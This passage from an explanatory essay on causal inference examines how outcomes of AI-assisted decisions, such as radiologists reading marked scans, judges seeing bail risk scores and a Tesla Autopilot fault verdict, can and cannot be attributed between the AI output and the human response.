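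A hospital could observe all four rates behind this table. Last year's marks change the radiologist's skill and today's mark changes the reading, so the hospital can switch off today's mark and leave the changed skill in place. If today's mark prompts a second look, however, switching off the mark also removes the second look. The last column requires skill to be the only thing that changed, but a radiologist who has used the software for a year may also trust it more or have grown tired of its alerts. The habituation effect would then include those changes too.

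### Approving a draft that was never written

A radiologist can look twice at an unmarked scan, so all four combinations of mark and second look make sense. But if the software instead drafts a letter calling the patient back, and M is 1 when the radiologist approves the draft, then Y(0, 1) would be the outcome of approving a draft that the software never wrote. That situation is impossible, so Y(0, 1) is undefined, not just unobservable.

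Sales and Pane (2018), in *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology*, faced the same problem with algebra software that gives students hints when they ask for them. In the trial they analysed, the control group had no access to the software and so could not request hints. Sales and Pane call Y(0, 1) meaningless in this case and drop every quantity that requires it.

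The total effect is still well defined, because it only compares outcomes with and without the software. So are contrasts with the output present, such as Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the effect of approval when there is a draft. Since nobody can approve a missing draft, M(0) is always 0, and the pure direct effect equals the CDE, Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). The total indirect effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, 0), is also well defined.

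The pure indirect effect has no meaning here because it contains Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). The additive interaction, the mediated interaction and the total direct effect also contain Y(0, 1), so they have no meaning either. Adding the mediated interaction to the pure indirect effect cancels Y(0, 1), so their sum does have a meaning.

Suppose radiologists find 13% of tumours without a draft, 15% when they reject a draft and 80% when they approve one. Suppose also that they approve 70% of drafts, regardless of how visible the tumour is. The total effect is again 0.475, which splits into a direct effect of 0.02 and an indirect effect of 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455. The indirect effect can't be divided further, even with more data.

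*Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) notes that the common approaches to mediation all assume that an outcome Y(a, m) exists for every combination of treatment a and mediator m. It proposes interventions that give the mediator the distribution it would have had without treatment. In the drafts example, this means that nobody approves the draft, so the results are again 0.02 and 0.455.

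Choosing a different M sometimes avoids the problem. "Calls the patient back" is defined with or without a draft. "Agrees with the software" is also defined if the software produces its output without showing it, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. In the bail study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decisions matched 69.9% of the recommendations the judge could not see and 75.5% of those the judge could, though the matches with hidden recommendations can't be responses to them.

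### Hints as an event and as a trait

Sales and Pane analysed the hints in two ways, which differ much as a second look differs from skill. They first treated requests for hints as an event that affects learning. Students counted as heavy users if they asked for hints on more than about 60% of the problems they struggled with, and 30% of the students with the software did. Heavy users scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on the final test than similar classmates. This gives an indirect effect of 0.30 × (−0.14), or about −0.04. The estimated direct effect was 0.18, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.39.

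M also had a slightly different meaning in the two groups. Students with M = 0 had usually asked for a few hints if they had the software, and none if they didn't. Only five students with the software asked for no hints, and they barely used the software.

Sales and Pane then treated the tendency to ask for hints as a trait that every student has, including students who never got the software. This approach, principal stratification, groups people by how they would respond and estimates the total effect in each group, without requiring Y(0, 1). There was a 0.75 probability that the software helped students more if they tended to ask for more hints, though the data were also consistent with a slightly negative relationship.

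Asking for hints appeared to lower scores, but the students inclined to ask appeared to gain more from the software. Sales and Pane explain that both can be true, because those students may benefit more from other parts of the software. Both results are uncertain. The apparent harm from hints could be due to an unmeasured difference between students that matters as much as their earlier test scores. The finding about who gains more relies on principal stratification, which uses a model that the data can't fully check.

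### Outputs that consist of text

A mark is a simple signal, but drafts differ in content, and people respond to that content. The same act of approval has opposite results if one letter describes the tumour and another reports the scan as clear. The average effect of "a draft" therefore depends on which drafts the software wrote.

Comparing exact texts is a poor alternative. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) uses the example of course descriptions that might attract more students. Almost no description occurs twice, so the data contain no comparison group for a particular description. Even if there were one, no university would want the same description for every course.

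Wibisono and Wang compare features of the text instead. They score each text on a feature such as formality, where the score could be the proportion of readers who would call the text formal. The effect of the feature is the difference in average outcomes between a mix of texts that favours high scores and one that favours low scores. Their method searches for the feature with the largest effect, but an analyst could also choose a feature in advance, such as whether a draft mentions the tumour.

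Comparing drafts with other drafts also solves the missing counterfactual problem, because there is always a draft to approve. Let A be 1 if the draft mentions the tumour and 0 if it calls the scan clear. Suppose radiologists approve 80% of the drafts that mention the tumour and 60% of those that don't. An approved draft leads to a biopsy if and only if it mentions the tumour. A radiologist who rejects a draft finds the tumour 13% of the time, whichever kind of draft it was.

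The additive interaction is 1 − 0.13 − 0 + 0.13 = 1, so the reference interaction is 0.60 and the mediated interaction is 0.20. The CDE is 0. The pure indirect effect is (0 − 0.13) × 0.20 = −0.026, because approving more drafts would do harm if the drafts called the scans clear. The total effect is 0.774. All four components now have a meaning, but they describe the effect of what the draft says, no longer the effect of having the software.

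Drafts that mention the tumour may also be longer or more urgent in tone, or come from scans where the tumour is easier to see. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates of a text feature's effect can be badly biased because the text mixes that feature with other information. Their method uses a language model to generate texts that vary in the feature, then adjusts statistically for the remaining differences.

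Much of the formal work on AI advice concerns outputs simpler than generated text. Wang and Baiocchi limit their definitions to a single recommended decision or action, though they think the same ideas apply to generative models. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also leaves generated text out of its causal framework.

### Potential decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess describe a person's response by listing what that person would decide under each possible recommendation, and call these potential decisions. Suppose the software can recommend calling the patient back (1), recommend against it (0) or give no recommendation (∅). The radiologist then has three potential decisions, D(1), D(0) and D(∅), each of which is either to call the patient back or not.

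That makes eight possible patterns, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four types. People who ignore the software make the same decision with any recommendation or none. People who comply do what it recommends, and people who defy it do the opposite. People of the fourth type make one decision without a recommendation and the opposite decision after any recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess later assume that a recommendation never moves anyone away from the decision it recommends, which leaves only the people who ignore the software and those who comply.

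If the marks in the scan example are recommendations to call the patient back, this assumption divides 1,000 scans into three groups. Radiologists would call back 130 patients with or without a mark, would not call back 395 either way, and would call back 475 only with a mark. The total effect of 0.475 is the proportion of scans on which the mark changes the radiologist's decision.

No one can identify the 475 patients from the records, because the 605 whom radiologists call back after a mark include 130 whom they would have called back anyway. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* describes the same difficulty in trials where some patients die before researchers can measure the outcome. Each observed group is a mixture of two hidden types.

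Potential decisions avoid the problem of the unwritten draft, because D(∅) is what the radiologist decides without a recommendation. They also distinguish no recommendation from a recommendation against calling the patient back, which a yes-or-no variable for the mark can treat as the same. If radiologists know that the software is running, they may take an unmarked scan to be clear. Their decision could then differ from the one they would make in a hospital without the software, as McLaughlin and Spiess explicitly allow. If it does, the effect of marking a scan differs from the effect of installing the software.

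McLaughlin and Spiess also let potential decisions depend on the whole rule that produces the recommendations. A manager may respond differently to "hire" when the software recommends everyone than when it recommends only a few people. The interface and the manager's experience with the software can matter too. A person's type can therefore change. For example, a radiologist who complies with rare marks may ignore frequent ones.

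McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision, so the recommendation and the decision do not interact. Instead, the software interacts with the radiologist's skill, which affects who follows its marks and on which scans. For example, a skilled radiologist might follow a mark on a tumour and ignore one on a harmless blood vessel, while a less skilled colleague follows both. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) looks for such differences between cases by estimating how a risk score changes judges' decisions for arrestees at different levels of risk.

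## Why the outcome has no single share due to the AI

Suppose a hospital has decided what M stands for, such as the second look, and knows every rate in the scan example exactly. It still can't calculate what percentage of the result is due to the software. More data would not help, because the hospital already has all the relevant facts and they don't determine that percentage.

### The argument

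The argument is simplest in the "both needed" case, where the radiologist finds the tumour only with a mark and a second look together. It has three premises:

1. The shares of all the causes sum to 100%.
2. A cause's share depends only on what would happen with each cause present or absent.
3. In the "both needed" case, removing either the mark or the second look removes the whole outcome, and neither achieves anything alone.

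The mark and the second look each get 100% if an analyst measures a cause by how much of the outcome would be lost without it, and 0% if the analyst measures it by what it adds alone. Neither pair of figures sums to 100%, so to get shares that do, the analyst has to add a rule for dividing the outcome, and that rule is a convention. A 50–50 split and an 80–20 split are both consistent with everything that would happen to the scan with or without each cause.

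The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar point about genes and environment in 1974. If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is nothing comparable to count. In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted cases like this with Newtonian physics, where each force contributes separately to an object's acceleration and the contributions add up.

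The argument against a single share applies only to causes that interact. If the chance of finding the tumour with both the mark and the second look had been 0.30 instead of 0.80, their effects would simply have added together, like the work of the two bricklayers. The mark would have added 0.05 with or without a second look, and the second look would have added 0.15 with or without a mark. Of their joint gain of 0.20, 25% would have been due to the mark and 75% to the second look, whichever way the analyst measured it.

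The argument also doesn't change the total effect of the AI output, which is still 1 in the "both needed" case and 0.475 in the scan example. A hospital deciding whether to pay for the software needs the total effect, not a share. A convention is necessary only when someone wants to divide the result between the software and the radiologist.

### How much passes through the radiologist

If the software were credited with the part of the total effect that does not pass through the second look, its share would depend on which indirect effect is subtracted. In the scan example, the total effect is 0.475. The pure indirect effect is 0.075, or 16% of the total, which would leave 84% for the software. The total indirect effect is 0.325, or 68%, which would leave 32%. Both calculations are correct, and the two indirect effects differ by the mediated interaction of 0.25.

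The whole 0.475 is an effect of the mark, including the part that passes through the radiologist, and the hospital would lose all of it if it switched the marks off. Neither remainder would therefore be the software's share.

Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, calls the existence of two different splits a "glaring problem" and looks for a reason to prefer one. Lee sorts people by how they respond to the treatment. In the scan example, some radiologists would never look again, some would look again only with a mark, some only without one, and some either way. Lee argues that an interaction can occur only when the treatment and the mediator are both present, here when a radiologist looks again at a marked scan. That gives a direct effect of 0.05, an indirect effect of 0.075 and an interaction of 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. If the effect has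 to be split into two parts, Lee prefers to count the interaction as direct, which makes 16% of the effect indirect.

However, Lee acknowledges that the preferred split changes if the treatment and the control swap places. Suppose the hospital already uses marks and asks what would happen if it removed them, so that "no mark" is now the treatment. Detection falls by 0.475, of which, by Lee's reasoning, 0.05 is direct, 0.325 indirect and 0.10 interaction. The indirect share rises from 16% to 68%, although the software, the radiologists and the scans are the same. Lee's approach could still be useful where everyone agrees which condition is the treatment, but the percentage would depend on that agreement.

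### Losses that sum to more than 100%

Another approach is to divide the combined gain between the mark and the second look. The chance of finding the tumour is 0.80 with both and 0.10 with neither, so the combined gain is 0.70.

| Measure | Mark | Second look | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if only this one is missing | 0.55 (79%) | 0.65 (93%) | 1.20 (171%) |
| Gain if only this one is present | 0.05 (7%) | 0.15 (21%) | 0.20 (29%) |

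The percentages are relative to the 0.70, and their sums look slightly off because of rounding. The losses add up to more than 100% because both include the additive interaction of 0.50, which disappears if either of the two is missing. The gains add up to less than 100% because neither includes it.

The same thing happens with the hospital's actual detections. Radiologists find 605 tumours in 1,000 marked scans. If the hospital switched off the marks, they would find 475 fewer. If it kept the marks but banned second looks, they would find 150, a loss of 455. The two losses add up to 930, more than the number of tumours found. Both figures are correct, but their sum is meaningless. A manager considering cancelling the software needs the 475, and one considering cutting the time for each scan needs the 455.

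An analyst can force the figures to sum to 100% by dividing each by their total. Dividing 0.55 and 0.65 by 1.20 gives the mark 46% and the second look 54%. Dividing 0.05 and 0.15 by 0.20 gives the mark 25% and the second look 75%. Both pairs look like shares, but they differ even though they come from the same four detection rates.

### Fixing the response at a different level

The controlled direct effect (CDE) compares outcomes with and without the mark while holding the radiologist's response fixed. Its value depends on which response the analyst fixes, so it doesn't give a single measure of what the software does by itself. The CDE is 0.05 if the radiologist never looks again. If the radiologist always looks again, the mark raises the chance of finding the tumour from 0.25 to 0.80, and the CDE is 0.55.

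| Component | Response fixed at "no second look" | Response fixed at "second look" |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| INTref | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| INTmed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| PIE | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Total effect | 0.475 | 0.475 |

The reference interaction changes because it adjusts the CDE for what radiologists would actually do without marks. If the CDE is calculated as though nobody looks again, the adjustment is +0.10 for the 20% who would. If it is calculated as though everybody looks again, the adjustment is −0.50 × 0.80 = −0.40 for the 80% who wouldn't. Either way, the CDE and the reference interaction sum to 0.15, the pure direct effect.

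The CDE is 11% of the total effect in one column and 116% in the other. Neither column is more correct. A hospital should use 0.05 if it plans to forbid second looks and 0.55 if it plans to require them. Readers therefore need to know which response a reported CDE assumes.

### Changing the scale

The additive interaction prevents a unique AI share, so an analyst might try to remove the interaction by measuring the outcome on another scale. Suppose the chance of finding a tumour were 0.1 with neither mark nor second look, 0.2 with only the mark, 0.3 with only the second look and 0.6 with both. The additive interaction is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2. In ratios, however, there is no interaction, because the mark always doubles the chance and the second look always triples it, so together they multiply it by 6.

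Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, because log 6 = log 2 + log 3. Dividing each term by log 6 gives 39% for the mark and 61% for the second look. These are proper shares in that they sum to 100% and don't depend on which cause the analyst removes first.

These are shares of the logarithm of the risk, but a hospital cares about how many tumours are detected. In 1,000 scans, the mark and the second look together lead to 500 more detections. A 39% share of those is 195, but no change to the marks would add or remove 195 detections. Introducing marks adds 100 detections if there are no second looks and 300 if there are.

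The log shares also depend on whether the analyst counts the tumours that radiologists find or those they miss. The chances of missing a tumour are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Without an interaction in these ratios, the chance of a miss with both would be 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.62. It is actually 0.4, so there is an interaction, and the log shares do not sum to 100%. Both counts describe the same results, so a measure of the software's share should not depend on which one the analyst uses.

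Logarithms don't remove the interaction in the original scan example, because it is present in ratios too. But an analyst could invent a scale that does, for example by assigning the scores 0, 1, 9 and 10 to the four rates, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.80. Higher rates get higher scores, and the score for both (10) is the sum of the scores for each alone (1 and 9), so there is no interaction and the mark's share is 10%. The scores 0, 4, 5 and 9 also meet these conditions, but they give the mark 44%. By choosing the scores, the analyst can give the mark any share above 0% and below 50%.

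In the "both needed" case, even an invented scale cannot make the scores add up. Three of the four results are the same (the radiologist misses the tumour), so they must receive the same score. The scores can then add up only if the fourth result, finding the tumour, receives the same score as missing it.

### Three rules for dividing the credit

Perhaps the obvious convention is to split the outcome equally. In the "both needed" case, the mark and the second look are equally necessary and each is useless without the other, so giving more to one would seem arbitrary. If shares must sum to 100% and similar causes must get similar shares, 50% each is the only answer. Shapley values generalise this result into a theorem.

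The 50% share can't be used to predict what would happen without the mark. If finding the tumour required both the mark and the second look, removing the mark would mean missing the tumour. If either would have been enough, and the radiologist would have looked again anyway, removing the mark would change nothing, but an equal split would still give it 50%. A hospital that knew only the 50% could not tell whether cancelling the software would lead it to miss every such tumour or none of them.

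The equal split also depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes. A second look helps only if the radiologist goes back to the scan and recognises the tumour. If these count as two causes, there are three necessary causes, and the mark's share drops from a half to a third. If the doctor who ordered the scan also counts, it drops to a quarter. In the main scan example, the second look alone adds 0.15 and the mark alone adds only 0.05. The two causes aren't alike, so the principle of treating similar causes similarly doesn't determine a split.

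In the "both needed" case, the total effect of the mark is the whole outcome, because the mark prompts the second look. Someone might therefore give the software all the credit, since the second look did not prompt the mark. But a 100% share for the software would leave 0% for the second look, even though a radiologist who ignored the mark would have missed the tumour.

Crediting whatever prompted the response also has no clear stopping point. A manager's decision to buy the software led to the mark, and a sales call may have led to that decision. By the same reasoning, the salesperson should get 100% of the credit and the software none. The rule is also incomplete when some responses would have happened anyway. The mark prompted 500 of the 700 second looks per 1,000 marked scans. The other 200 would have happened without the mark but find far more tumours because of it, and the rule gives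 no way to divide the credit for those tumours.

The order of events can't settle how to divide the credit. The opposite rule credits the radiologist, who acted last and made the decision. If the software instead showed its mark only when a radiologist opened a scan for the second time, finding the tumour would still require both the mark and the second look, so the table of outcomes for each combination would be unchanged. But the software would now act last, so the same rule would give it all the credit.

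There can be good reasons to hold the last person responsible. A radiologist, unlike software, has a professional duty to examine the scan. But that duty doesn't establish how much the outcome depended on the radiologist. A hospital could record the radiologist as responsible for a reading without giving any percentage.

### Degrees of causation

Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) argues that it does, and points out that people often talk as if it did, such as when they ask which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river. That question makes sense, and if one factory released 70 tonnes of a chemical and the other released 30, we can also give each factory a percentage, because the tonnes add up. The question would be harder to answer if the factories released different chemicals that were harmless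 until they mixed.

*Causal Contribution* (Kaiserman 2016) takes a more cautious position. It denies that causation itself has degrees but holds that several causes can contribute to different extents when they jointly bring something about, and it analyses these contributions in terms of probability. The scan example supports part of this idea. The second look matters more than the mark, whether one measures the loss in detection rate without it (0.65 against 0.55) or the gain from it alone (0.15 against 0.05). The difference is 0.10 on both measures. With two causes, the measures always give the same difference, because it equals the detection rate with only the second look minus the rate with only the mark.

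In one clear sense, then, the second look contributes more than the mark when the hospital controls both. The four rates do not determine how much more in percentage terms, because the ratio of the two contributions is about 1.2 to 1 if the analyst measures losses and 3 to 1 if they measure gains. The comparison also ignores that marks prompt second looks.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause. If that number is k, the cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so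 each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

This measure is precisely defined and gives sensible results, but its values are not shares. The degrees of the 11 voters add up to 11/6, and those of the 6 voters add up to 6. In the "both needed" case, the outcome already depends on both the mark and the second look, so each has a degree of 1, for a total of 2. Chockler and Halpern can speak of degrees without contradicting the argument because they don't accept its first premise, that the figures must sum to 100%.

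Sartorio rejects all such proposals in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, arguing that there are no degrees of causation to measure. The issue matters in the ethics of war, where some philosophers hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. In one argument, she compares two pairs of assassins who fire at the same moment. In the first pair, each bullet alone would have killed the victim, while in the second, the victim dies only because both bullets hit. If a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being necessary, the second pair contributes more, but if closeness to being sufficient is the measure, the first pair does.

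The two measures in the scan example differ in the same way. The loss without the mark reflects how necessary it was, and the gain from the mark alone reflects how close it came to being sufficient. In the "both needed" case, the first measure gives each cause 100% and the second gives each 0%. A defender of degrees could reply that one measure is right for a particular purpose, such as deciding what to fund. That seems reasonable, but then the answer has to include the purpose. Some critics go further and suggest that people could use other things that clearly come in degrees, such as probability or the amount of harm, for whatever they want from degrees of causation.

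### Percentages of fault in court

Courts routinely assign percentages to joint causes, including in cases about AI. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was reaching for a phone he had dropped as he drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. His Tesla Model S was equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025).

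The jury's percentage determined Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury set those damages at $59 million for the death and $70 million for the injuries. Tesla's 33% share of the $129 million was about $42.6 million. The percentage did not apply to the $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

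Each side in the case pointed to a different way the crash could have been avoided, so the verdict may not be the counterexample to the argument that it seems to be. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) notes that McGee admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Two experts for the plaintiffs testified that Tesla could have prevented the crash with better warnings and a different design. Their proposed changes included restricting where Autopilot could operate, monitoring the driver with a camera and braking automatically for obstacles outside the lane.

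If McGee and the experts are all correct, this is a "both needed" case. An attentive driver would have prevented the whole crash, and so would a better design. The causal facts are then the same for both, so the 67% and 33% split can't come from those facts.

The percentages measure fault. Florida's comparative fault law, in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), requires courts to enter judgment against each liable party according to its "percentage of fault". Hanson Bridgett likewise describes the jury's figures as shares of negligence. A jury can reasonably conclude that a driver who took his eyes off the road fell further below the legal standard of care than the company that designed the car, even if the crash depended equally on both. The jurors may also have considered how closely each party's conduct was connected to the crash, but the percentages don't show how much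 weight they gave this.

The jury assigned the 33% to Tesla, for its decisions about design and warnings, and not to Autopilot. Florida's statute apportions fault among people and organisations, including those who are not parties to the case if the defendant proves that they were at fault. So the percentages also depend on whom the jury can consider. If Tesla had proved that someone else was partly at fault, for instance for negligently maintaining the road, the jury would have had to divide the same 100% three ways.

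Florida previously followed the common-law rule of joint and several liability, which let an injured person recover the full amount from any one of the defendants who caused the injury. Rumberger's *Potential Exposure Under Florida’s Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape* explains that this rule rested on the assumption that injuries were indivisible and that there was no means of apportioning fault. Under that rule, Tesla could have had to pay the whole $129 million in compensatory damages.

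The joint rule fits the causal facts of a "both needed" case better, because removing either party's conduct would have prevented all of the harm. But under this rule, a defendant who was only slightly at fault may have to pay for everything. Comparative fault avoids this by dividing the damages according to a convention.

Legislators have changed the convention several times. The version of the statute that the Florida Supreme Court considered in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993) imposed joint liability for economic losses, such as medical bills, on any defendant at least as much at fault as the injured person. The current version doesn't. In 2011 the legislature also retroactively overruled the court's decision on how to apportion fault when a defective product makes an accident worse. A retroactive law can change who owes what for an old crash without changing what caused it.

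The statute also sets a threshold for recovery. In most negligence cases, people who are 50% at fault for their own injuries can recover half of their damages, while those who are 51% at fault recover nothing. Whether or not this is good policy, the defendant's causal contribution does not disappear at 51%.

Tesla's main objection to the verdict is that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was pressing the accelerator and looking for his phone, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. This is a version of the view that the person who acted last deserves all the blame. The judge had largely rejected this kind of argument before the trial. She ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

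In February 2026 the same judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July several business groups supported Tesla, arguing that manufacturers would abandon useful safety features if they had to pay for reckless misuse (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered in September that McGee had been misled about the safety of Autopilot and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal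 Crash Verdict*, 2026).

Much of this dispute is about the potential outcomes Y(A, M). Let A be 1 for the car as Tesla designed and presented it and 0 for the car with the changes the plaintiffs wanted. Let M be 1 if the driver stops paying attention, and Y be 1 if there is a crash. Everyone seems to accept that Y(1, 0) is 0, since an attentive driver would have stopped. Tesla claims that Y(0, 1) is 1, meaning an inattentive driver would have crashed even the redesigned car, while the plaintiffs' experts claim it is 0.

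The plaintiffs' argument that McGee was misled is about M(0), whether he would have been inattentive in a car that Tesla had designed and presented differently. If he would have paid attention, then the crash would not have happened without Tesla's choices, even if Tesla is right about Y(0, 1). If he would have been just as inattentive, Tesla's choices mattered only if the redesigned car could have stopped in time.

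Evidence can help answer both of these questions, though not beyond doubt for a single crash. Depending on the answers, the total effect of Tesla's choices on this crash is either 1 or 0, and it can't be 0.33.

### Percentages of credit for work

Schemes for dividing credit between people and AI systems face a similar problem, although fewer of them have the force of law. Software can record which words a person typed and which a language model generated, and the record is easy to turn into a percentage, but that percentage describes only the text. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, points out that a person may write every sentence of a document whose central idea came from an AI system, or may have the AI write most of the text while carrying out the person's own plan. Judged by word counts, the person could seem to have done everything in the first case and very little in the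 second.

More detailed records can help with this. Ye describes research that breaks a collaboration into goals and requirements and traces how each side influenced them during a conversation. In that research, the AI system tended to have little influence on the overall direction and more on small decisions, some of which users didn't notice. Such a record could be good evidence of what the AI output changed. But Ye argues that no record can determine whether a contribution was legitimate, whether it should reduce someone's professional credit, or who is responsible if the work causes harm. Those questions depend on the norms of the setting.

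Suppose a language model suggests an objection to a paper during peer review, and the reviewer checks it, agrees with it and includes it in the review. The reviewer would not have thought of the objection without the model, and the editor would not have seen it if the reviewer had left it out. As with the mark and the second look, the suggestion and the reviewer's decision to include it were both necessary. Ye asks whether the reviewer understands the objection and can defend it. If so, the reviewer can take full responsibility for it, and the editor doesn't need to know what percentage came from the model.

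Ye also describes a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists often used AI for drafting, summarising and translation but were reluctant to tell their colleagues, who might see its use as a sign of laziness or weak editorial standards. In such a newsroom, a journalist who discloses using AI may get less credit than one who hides it, even if the AI output made the same difference to both articles.

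## What trials of AI-assisted people show about interaction

The scan example gives all four detection rates, for scans with and without a mark and with and without a second look. Researchers who study real AI systems have to estimate such rates. In most of their trials, they randomly assign people to see the AI output or not. That is enough to estimate the total effect, but not to split it into components, because people in both groups still choose how to respond.

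### A risk score for bail decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or imposes cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. A formula then turns these three risk estimates into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

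The judge saw the PSA in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it. The latest version of the study, published in September 2025, analyses 1,891 first arrests, which are interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, not as final.

The PSA produced a recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it. An earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts, from which one can calculate how often the judge imposed cash bail:

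| Recommendation | Cash bail, PSA hidden | Cash bail, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The PSA seems to have made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others. These changes nearly cancelled out, so someone who saw only the bottom row might think the judge had ignored the PSA. The 5.6-percentage-point rise in agreement mentioned earlier has a standard error of 2.0, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 9.5.

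Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation raised the use of cash bail by about 8 percentage points when the PSA recommended cash bail and lowered it by about 3 points when the PSA didn't. In Knol and VanderWeele's terms, this is effect modification, not interaction, because the researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation but not whether the PSA recommended cash bail.

The trial was single-blind. The arrested person didn't know whether the judge had seen the PSA, so the PSA could affect that person's later behaviour only through the judge's decision. If M is the decision, the direct effect and both interaction components are zero by design, as they were when M was the radiologist's decision to call the patient back. Any interaction between the PSA and the judge's own reasoning happened before the decision, and the trial didn't measure that reasoning.

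### Mistakes that nobody can observe

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the person would have done if released on a signature bond. Releasing someone who then commits a crime is a false negative, which appears in the records. Imposing cash bail on someone who would have committed no crime is a false positive, which nobody can observe because the person wasn't released on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

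Randomisation solves part of the problem by letting researchers measure the change in false positives without knowing how many there are. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people, of whom 750 would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. The judge releases 600 of the 750 without the PSA and 620 with it, so false positives fall from 150 to 130. The researchers don't know the 750, so they don't know the 150 or the 130. But they can see that releases of people who committed no crime rose by 20, and since randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, they can infer that false positives fell by 20.

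With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the PSA made no statistically significant difference to false positives, false negatives or the overall error rate. They describe the estimates as relatively precise.

The PSA could not have made much difference in this trial, because the judge rarely changed a decision after seeing it. If seeing a recommendation never moved the judge away from it, the rise in agreement equals the proportion of decisions that changed, which is 5.6%. Apart from sampling error, the rate of mistakes could then have moved by at most 5.6 points in either direction, even if the recommendations had been perfect. The judge also released 705 people in each arm, so the PSA could have helped only by changing which people the judge released. Wang and Baiocchi note that, in general, a null result may reflect how a tool delivers its help rather than whether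 such help could be useful.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with high scores on all three risks. Compared with never showing it, this rule would lower the rate of mistakes by just 0.01.

### The score without the judge

No one in the trial received a decision from the PSA alone, but the researchers could still ask how it would have done because they had its recommendation for every case. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that researchers can run software on old cases to see what it would have recommended, but a person who has decided a case with the software's help can't go back and decide it without that help.

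However, outcomes are known for only some of the old cases. D'Amour once advised a company that made small loans, where loan officers approved or rejected each application. The records showed whether a borrower repaid when an officer had approved a loan that software would have rejected, but if the officer had rejected a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment to check.

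In the bail trial, the corresponding gap is the 89 people, out of 943 in the arm without the PSA, on whom the judge imposed cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond. The PSA was wrong about all 89 if they would all have committed crimes after release on a signature bond, and the judge was wrong about all 89 if none of them would have. Because they make up 9.4% of the arm, the difference between the PSA's and the judge's error rates could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide, even before sampling error. Combining the two arms narrows the range, because some people whom the judge would not have released in one arm resemble people released in the other.

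Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. When the outcome is new crime, the judge appears to do better than the PSA alone if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. Below that ratio, neither is clearly better.

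The excess of false positives is partly due to how the formula turns scores into recommendations. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A more lenient formula based on the same scores might have done better. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, also produced substantially more false positives than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts. Newer models could give different results.

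### Why "AI alone" is not one of the four cells

Trials often compare a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The AI-alone arm has no radiologist, so it differs from the scan table's cell with a mark but no second look, where a radiologist still reads the scan and decides what to do.

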